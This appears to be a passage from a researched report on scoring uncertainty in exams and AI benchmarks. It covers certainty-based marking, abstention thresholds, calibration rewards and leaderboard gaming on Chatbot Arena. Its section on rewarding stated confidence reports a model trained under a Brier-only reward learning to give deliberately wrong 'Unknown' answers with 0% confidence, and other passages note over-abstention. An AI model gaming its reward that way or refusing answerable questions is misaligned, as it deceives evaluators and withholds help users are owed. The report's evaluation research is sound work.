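Other studies found that penalties did little or no harm to women's scores. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna estimated from Turkish university entrance exams that women and high-ability students were significantly more averse to risk, but this had only a small effect on their scores. Penalties made the scores considerably more accurate by reducing guesswork, so the researchers favored keeping them. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in an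 economics exam for more than 500 Spanish students. Women did better than men on both sets of questions, and their lead was larger on the set with penalties.

Attitudes to risk clearly affect who answers, but how much they affect scores seems to vary from exam to exam. Benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers have the same problem, since a language model may score low because it knows little or because it answers too rarely or too often.

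### Certainty-based marking at University College London

In 1994, University College London (UCL) introduced a scheme in which students choose one of three certainty levels for each answer. UCL first used it as a study aid and later in medical exams.

| Level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *p* | below 67% |
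| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 | 67–80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 | above 80% |

Level 2 beats level 1 when 4*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which means *p* is above two-thirds. Level 3 beats level 2 when *p* is above 80%. The scheme is therefore proper. An unsure student has no reason to leave a blank, since a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks. The online learning platform Moodle also offers the scheme, and its *Using certainty-based marking* explains that the levels have numbers because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people, much as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility".

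*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 UCL medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. Gardner-Medwin, who developed the scheme, tested the reliability of the marks by comparing each student's results on odd- and even-numbered questions. The correlation was 0.86 for certainty-based marks and 0.81 for the number of right answers.

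Some of that improvement could come from students being consistently bold or cautious, which isn't evidence of how much medicine they know. But certainty-based marks on one half of an exam also predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers did (a correlation of 0.83 against 0.81). In the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.43. Recording students' certainty therefore seems to have given examiners slightly more information about what the students knew.

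After much practice with feedback, most students were well calibrated. Where a student was right too often or too rarely for the confidence level chosen, Gardner-Medwin moved those answers to the level that matched the student's accuracy and raised the mark, so no student could blame a fail on poor calibration. The correction for underconfidence exceeded 2% on 18% of papers, while the correction for overconfidence did so on only 3%. In terms of Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this removed the penalty for poor calibration but kept the reward for resolution, because students still gained by separating their reliable answers from their doubtful ones.

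By 2006, students at more than 30 British universities had used certainty-based marking, according to *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006). But *Confidence-Based Marking*, a chapter on the UCL scheme, calls it a puzzle that students embraced the method so readily while teachers used it so little.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Students usually know the marking scheme before an exam, but benchmark questions rarely include one, so it is unclear whether a language model should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question. For example, the rule might be that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the instruction would be to make a best guess. They want developers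 to add such rules to well-known benchmarks because those benchmarks can easily outweigh a separate test of hallucination.

To see whether this would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, the researchers gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models from 2025. They tested each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. In the table, each arrow runs from the score without the check to the score with it, and the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

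| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

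When no rule was stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore leave the check out. With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

The penalty explains much of this result, since the check also improved the net score when the question did not mention the rule. But accuracy rose under an open rubric because the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers when there was no penalty and therefore no point in abstaining.

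Stating the rule helped the models adapt. Without the check, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the penalty, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

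### Whether models obey a threshold

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may be reacting to the rule's wording rather than its threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with short factual questions on four small open models, with three versions of each from successive stages of training. The rule gave partial credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

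Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the models' average abstention from 20% to 91% at that threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

The models were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when the confidence threshold is 50% should also decline it when the threshold is 90%. On average, the versions made this kind of contradictory choice on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst did so on 40%.

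One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Moon measured how strongly the choice depended on the threshold, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for following the rule perfectly, and the average was 0.04. Some models seem to have relied partly on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate a failure to apply the threshold.

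Moon's main results come from models far smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which responded to the penalty. But eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), also barely responded when they could answer "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% never increased their abstention by as much as 5 points.

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a calibrated probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, they also scored clearly better than with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA questions and applied the calibration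 to PopQA questions, the models scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have by always abstaining.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had similar trouble getting results to carry over from one set of questions to another. They trained a separate selector to decide which answers from the open model Qwen3-14B to release, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, it beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. The researchers also tried several ways of training the model itself to abstain by rewarding it according to the stated threshold, but none was consistently better than the others.

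### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to train a model to state a probability with each answer and reward it using a proper scoring rule. Developers train some weather models this way, but a language model also chooses the answer it is scored on, so it may score highest by giving a wrong one.

Let *c* be the model's stated confidence. If the reward is only the negative of the Brier score, the model gets −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If the model's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and it states 80% confidence, its expected reward is −0.16. A wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward. Even a model that is 99% sure of its answer would do slightly better by giving a wrong one with 0% confidence.

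Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026) that training can produce this behavior. They trained a small version of Qwen 2.5 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. When they rewarded only right answers, the model solved 95% of the easy problems in one set of mathematics questions. When they rewarded only the Brier score of its stated confidence, it solved 0.03%. Accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions they tried, and rewarding the logarithmic score had the same effect. Under some of the flawed rewards, the model ended up giving answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

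The remedy is to add a point for each right answer, so that the reward becomes 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *c* = *p*, which makes the last term zero and leaves *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

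The point for a right answer must count enough relative to the Brier score. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer and states its confidence, *p*, honestly. If the Brier score counts double, that reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all three rules.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | One point plus Brier score | One point plus double Brier score |
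|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

If the Brier score counts double, a model should therefore give up on questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Tan and colleagues found signs of this on reading questions from which they had removed some of the source material. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% when the model was rewarded only for right answers, 20% when the reward also included the Brier score at its ordinary weight, and 10% when that weight was doubled. Doubling the weight cut accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics questions but barely changed it on another. With the ordinary weight, the model was generally about as accurate as one rewarded only for right answers, and better calibrated. These experiments used small models and questions with definite answers, so they do not show how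 the reward would work for long or open-ended replies.

Averaging over error penalties gives the same reward, up to a constant factor. Suppose that at a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention scores zero. At 75%, an error loses three times what a right answer earns, as before. If an evaluator submits the model's answer at every threshold below its stated confidence *c*, abstains at the rest, and averages the scores evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the model gets *c* − *c*²/2 for a right answer and −*c*²/2 for a wrong one. These are half the rewards above, so the incentives are the same. An evaluator can therefore score a model across all thresholds by asking it for one probability.

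### Choosing a threshold for real users

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that benchmarks without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. A company that builds a product on a model could set the threshold itself, for example higher for medical advice than for trivia. But how well a model follows a stated rule can depend on the rest of the prompt. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to reply in a few words, the model answered more than 90%.

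No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. A benchmark could report results for several penalties, or score the model's stated confidence and let each user choose a threshold for acting on it, as a rain forecast does. A benchmark for medical questions might give more weight to high thresholds instead of averaging evenly over all of them. But publishing a probability doesn't protect users who ignore it and act on an answer that the model gave only a 10% chance of being right.

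Penalties could also make models abstain too much. The scoring partly discourages this, since with a penalty of 1, a model that abstains when it is 90% sure gives up an expected 0.8 points. But partial credit for abstaining can make a useless model look good. At a threshold of 90%, a model that never answers scores 0.90, and a perfect one scores 1. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though it needed to be only 10% sure to answer. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

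## Which institutional conditions carry over to AI evaluation

Institutions do not always adopt good scoring rules. Certainty-based marking, for example, worked well at University College London, but few teachers took it up. Some institutions began stating uncertainty, while others stopped doing so or never scored their forecasts. Their histories suggest what else AI evaluators might need.

### What the lasting cases have in common

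The table compares eight attempts to state uncertainty with the leaderboards that rank language models. "Partly" means a condition held for only some forecasts, years or forecasters.

| Case | Clearly defined events | Fast, plentiful outcomes | Proper score | Reference forecast | Independent scorer | Feedback to individual forecasters | Users who act on the number | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
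| US rain probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Since 1965 |
| ECMWF ensembles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Since about 1992 |
| CDC epidemic contests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since 2013 |
| Bank of England fan charts | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Few | Since 1996, without regular scoring |
| IARPA tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2011–2015 |
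| Canadian intelligence unit | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not known | No | At least 2005–2011 |
| US intelligence reports | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Words only |
| UN climate panel | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Mostly words |
| Language model leaderboards | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Few | – |

Only the first three institutions still issue numerical probabilities and score them regularly. In all three, forecasters learn within days or weeks what happened, someone compares their scores with a simple reference forecast, and people use the numbers to make decisions.

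The IARPA tournament had every condition except users who depended on its forecasts, and it ended after four years. This is weak evidence that such users keep a practice going, because IARPA funds research projects for limited periods and the tournament would probably have ended anyway.

The Weather Bureau and ECMWF verified their own forecasts, so having an independent scorer does not distinguish the lasting cases from the others. The CDC's contest survived four seasons with an improper scoring rule, so a proper one does not seem necessary for a practice to last.

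Eight cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Having users who act on the number is the only condition in the table that is present in all three lasting cases and absent from the others. If a condition held in three of the eight cases purely by chance, it would match the three lasting cases one time in 56. With seven such conditions to check, the chance that at least one would match is about one in eight. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people can learn to rely on a forecast only if an institution keeps publishing it. Two of the three lasting cases also come from meteorology, so something else about that profession could explain both.

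### How AI benchmarks differ from weather forecasts

AI evaluators get outcomes much faster than meteorologists do. A benchmark can produce 3,000 outcomes in a day, while an office that makes four rain forecasts a day needs about two years to collect that many.

Benchmarks are this fast because their questions already have answers, but those answers can leak into training data. A model that has memorized an answer can give it with 99% confidence and be right, so leaked answers can improve its apparent calibration as well as its accuracy.

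Developers also get plenty of feedback, which they use to choose their data and methods. Weather centers do the same, but their forecasts are tested against new weather each day. When an AI evaluation uses a fixed set of questions, a developer can raise a model's score without making it better at anything else.

Open-ended work is harder to score because people may not agree on what counts as success. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes tests that use lists of criteria, automatic checks and other language models as judges. Some of these tests discourage risky guesses. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out tasks in simulated business software. The score is the share of objectives completed, but it falls to zero if the model does anything the task prohibits. For example, a model that has completed four of five objectives has a score of 0.8. Trying to complete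 the fifth could raise the score to 1, or lower it to 0 if the model breaks a prohibition. If those are the only possible results, the model should try only if its chance of success is above 80%.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a model zero on any task where its document contains a serious hallucination. But handing in nothing also gets zero, so a model does no worse by inventing a source. An evaluator could instead ask the model for the probability that its work will pass. As with short answers, the score would have to reward both good work and an accurate probability.

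### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can often choose which test results to publish, whereas a weather office that publishes a forecast every morning cannot hide the bad ones. The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023 and now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine ratings like those used in chess. A model should win about 64% of the votes against one rated 100 points lower, and about 51% against one rated 10 points lower.

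*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. It found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. If the margin of error is 20 points either way (a standard deviation of about 10), the best of two identical versions will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

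Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise.

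The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

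Stanford HAI gives March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI and 1,494 for Google, so a temporary gain of 11 points would have put either xAI or Google first.

The two sides also disagree about training toward the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The experiment is still evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's score on one kind of test without improving the model in general.

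Neither side was disinterested. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time per developer. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows developers to test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete.

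Arena did make two other changes. If a developer releases a model that it has tested privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had dropped without notice, compared with 47 on its official list.

New votes reduce the effect of luck, but they do not stop a developer from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena sees this choice as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on what voters reward, and a voter who cannot check an answer may prefer a confident mistake to "I don't know".

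### Rescoring existing benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues propose rescoring well-known benchmarks instead of adding new ones. Rescoring could change which models lead, as Ravikumar shows with published results for eight models on the SimpleQA questions in 2024. The table gives the results for four of those models, with a penalty of 1 or 2 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 2 |
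|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 47% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 39% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 44% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 23% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first among the models, although it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. All the models scored below zero, so the ranking favored models that answered fewer questions.

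Ravikumar's remedy is to publish scores for a range of penalties for wrong answers. A model scores higher than it would by answering nothing whenever its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the threshold the penalty implies. So on these questions, o1-preview was worth consulting for someone willing to act on answers with less than a 47% chance of being right.

Penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. An audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular benchmark. If each error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would score 93.5 out of 100 with no penalty, but 35 with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer.

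Leaderboard operators are in the best position to adopt rescoring, because they can change the scoring rule for every developer at once, as the CDC did in 2019. A developer that acts alone and makes its model abstain more will fall in the accuracy rankings. New scores would not be comparable with older ones, but operators could publish results under both rules for a while. Artificial Analysis already changes the tests in its index often, so this loss of comparability seems tolerable.

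Ravikumar suggests first reporting the new scores beside the old ones, as Stanford's HELM leaderboard did with calibration. But an added score may never become the main one, as HELM's later flagship leaderboard showed.

Developers could game rescoring by choosing an abstention rate that suits the penalty in the headline ranking, which is another reason to publish results for a range of penalties. Ravikumar also warns that requiring a formal "abstain" response would favor companies that can retrain their models. Evaluators usually test open models with a fixed prompt, so the benchmark would need to explain the option in that prompt.

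### Reporting abstention and calibration beside accuracy

Ravikumar also wants leaderboards and research papers to report abstention rates and calibration along with accuracy. Their tests would include questions that a model lacks the information to answer, such as the current time in a town when the model has no access to a clock. Developers could publish these figures in their system cards without waiting for anyone else. This would let a developer show that its model is cautious, but a developer whose model often guesses when it lacks the information would have a reason to omit the figures.

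Calibration figures are easy to manipulate. A model may look better calibrated just because it answers only when it is confident, and in the 2024 results the share of unanswered questions ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. Calibration error also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, so a developer could choose the grouping that gives the lowest error. The Brier score requires no grouping. Ravikumar recommends that leaderboards specify the grouping method and show how many questions each model answered.

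Ravikumar compares a model that is always 95% confident and right 70% of the time with one that is always 50% confident and right half the time. He considers only the second safe where errors have very serious consequences. The models' Brier scores are similar, at 0.27 and 0.25, but a company that knows the first model's record can read its "95%" as 70%, which improves its score to 0.21. The second model's score can't be improved this way because its confidence already matches its accuracy. A buyer therefore needs to see accuracy as well as calibration.

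An overall abstention rate can also hide differences between groups of users. A model might decline medical questions in Swahili much more often than equally difficult ones in English. If it is also more accurate on the Swahili questions it answers, it is probably declining some that it could answer correctly. Ravikumar therefore recommends reporting both the abstention rate and the accuracy on answered questions for each group.

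### Hidden and future-dated questions

Evaluators can make it harder for developers to train on a test by keeping the questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of such tests to 40% of its index in September to discourage gaming. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reports a similar effort by the US standards agency, starting with models that handle both images and text. Private questions may also stay useful for longer, but they can still become too easy as models improve. According to Stanford HAI, tests designed to challenge models for years now do so for only months.

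Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key. The secrecy is also incomplete, because if a model runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models can collect every prompt Arena sends them. A developer could work out the answers and train its next model on them. Evaluators could forbid this by contract, but they would have trouble detecting violations, so they would also need to replace the questions regularly.

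ForecastBench and the AI Weather Quest use questions about future events, so the answers can't leak beforehand. A general leaderboard could add such questions if its operator were willing to wait for the results. Developers could still enter many models and advertise the luckiest, or enter only when the questions look easy. The Quest discourages both practices by limiting entries and requiring a forecast every week.

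### Independent scorers

The Weather Bureau scored its own forecasts, but this mattered little because anyone with a rain gauge could check them. AI evaluators have more power over the result, since they often choose the questions and graders and decide which scores to publish.

Some evaluators also earn money from the companies they rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. This revenue gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that most of its customers would dislike, though it is not evidence that Arena favors them.

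Alternatively, the organization that needs the forecasts can run the test itself, as the CDC did in its contests. A health service could test models on the kinds of questions its staff ask and set penalties that reflect the harm from a wrong answer. It would have to pay for the test, but the results would be more relevant than those of a general leaderboard. A developer could try to cheat by submitting a specially tuned version. Arena tries to prevent this by requiring written confirmation that a model listed before release is identical to the public version, and by removing the model if the two differ.

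### Official standards and purchasing rules

Official guidance has so far focused more on the uncertainty in benchmark scores than on the uncertainty that models express. If a model answers 80% of 3,000 questions correctly, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points. A buyer cannot tell from these figures whether the answers the model gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

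In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, gives guidance to outside evaluators. It asks them to report error bars, suggests private questions to reduce leaks, and tells them to check the calibration of the grader, which is often a language model. But in its instructions for designing and running tests, it does not ask for the calibration or abstention rate of the model under test.

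The network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents that draft as a voluntary way to make tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also from NIST, announces a separate report on the statistical analysis of benchmark results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a third document, which helps organizations design their own assessments. Those assessments could include calibration, although the announcement does not mention it.

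The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes the European Commission's instruction that "accuracy" here means the ability to perform the intended task, not just statistical accuracy. Davenport gives the example of a test for a rare cancer that always returns "no cancer". Such a test is usually right but useless, like always forecasting "no tornado".

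The Commission's definition is broad enough to allow a calibration requirement. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards bodies, includes requirements for accuracy in any sector, but its abstract does not mention calibration.

Large buyers can act before a standard exists. A government department could choose a test, ask every bidder for the share of questions its model got right, got wrong and left unanswered, and rank the bidders using its own error penalty. The department would have to pay for the test and might get fewer bids. But developers with well-calibrated models would gain a commercial advantage, and the scores, unlike those on most leaderboards, would have users who act on them.

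A bidder could still do well by declining most of the questions, so the buyer would need to require the model to answer a minimum share of them. The buyer could also keep checking a sample of the model's answers after the purchase, when the questions come from the buyer's staff and the developer cannot know them in advance.

Regulators could require developers to disclose every result from outside tests, as Singh and colleagues proposed for Arena. Buyers would see the failures as well as the successes, but developers could no longer try out unfinished models on those tests in private. Developers could get around a rule that covered only outside tests by comparing versions in-house and submitting only the best one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators record their plans before a test begins. This would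 make missing results easier to notice, as long as someone other than the developer keeps the record.
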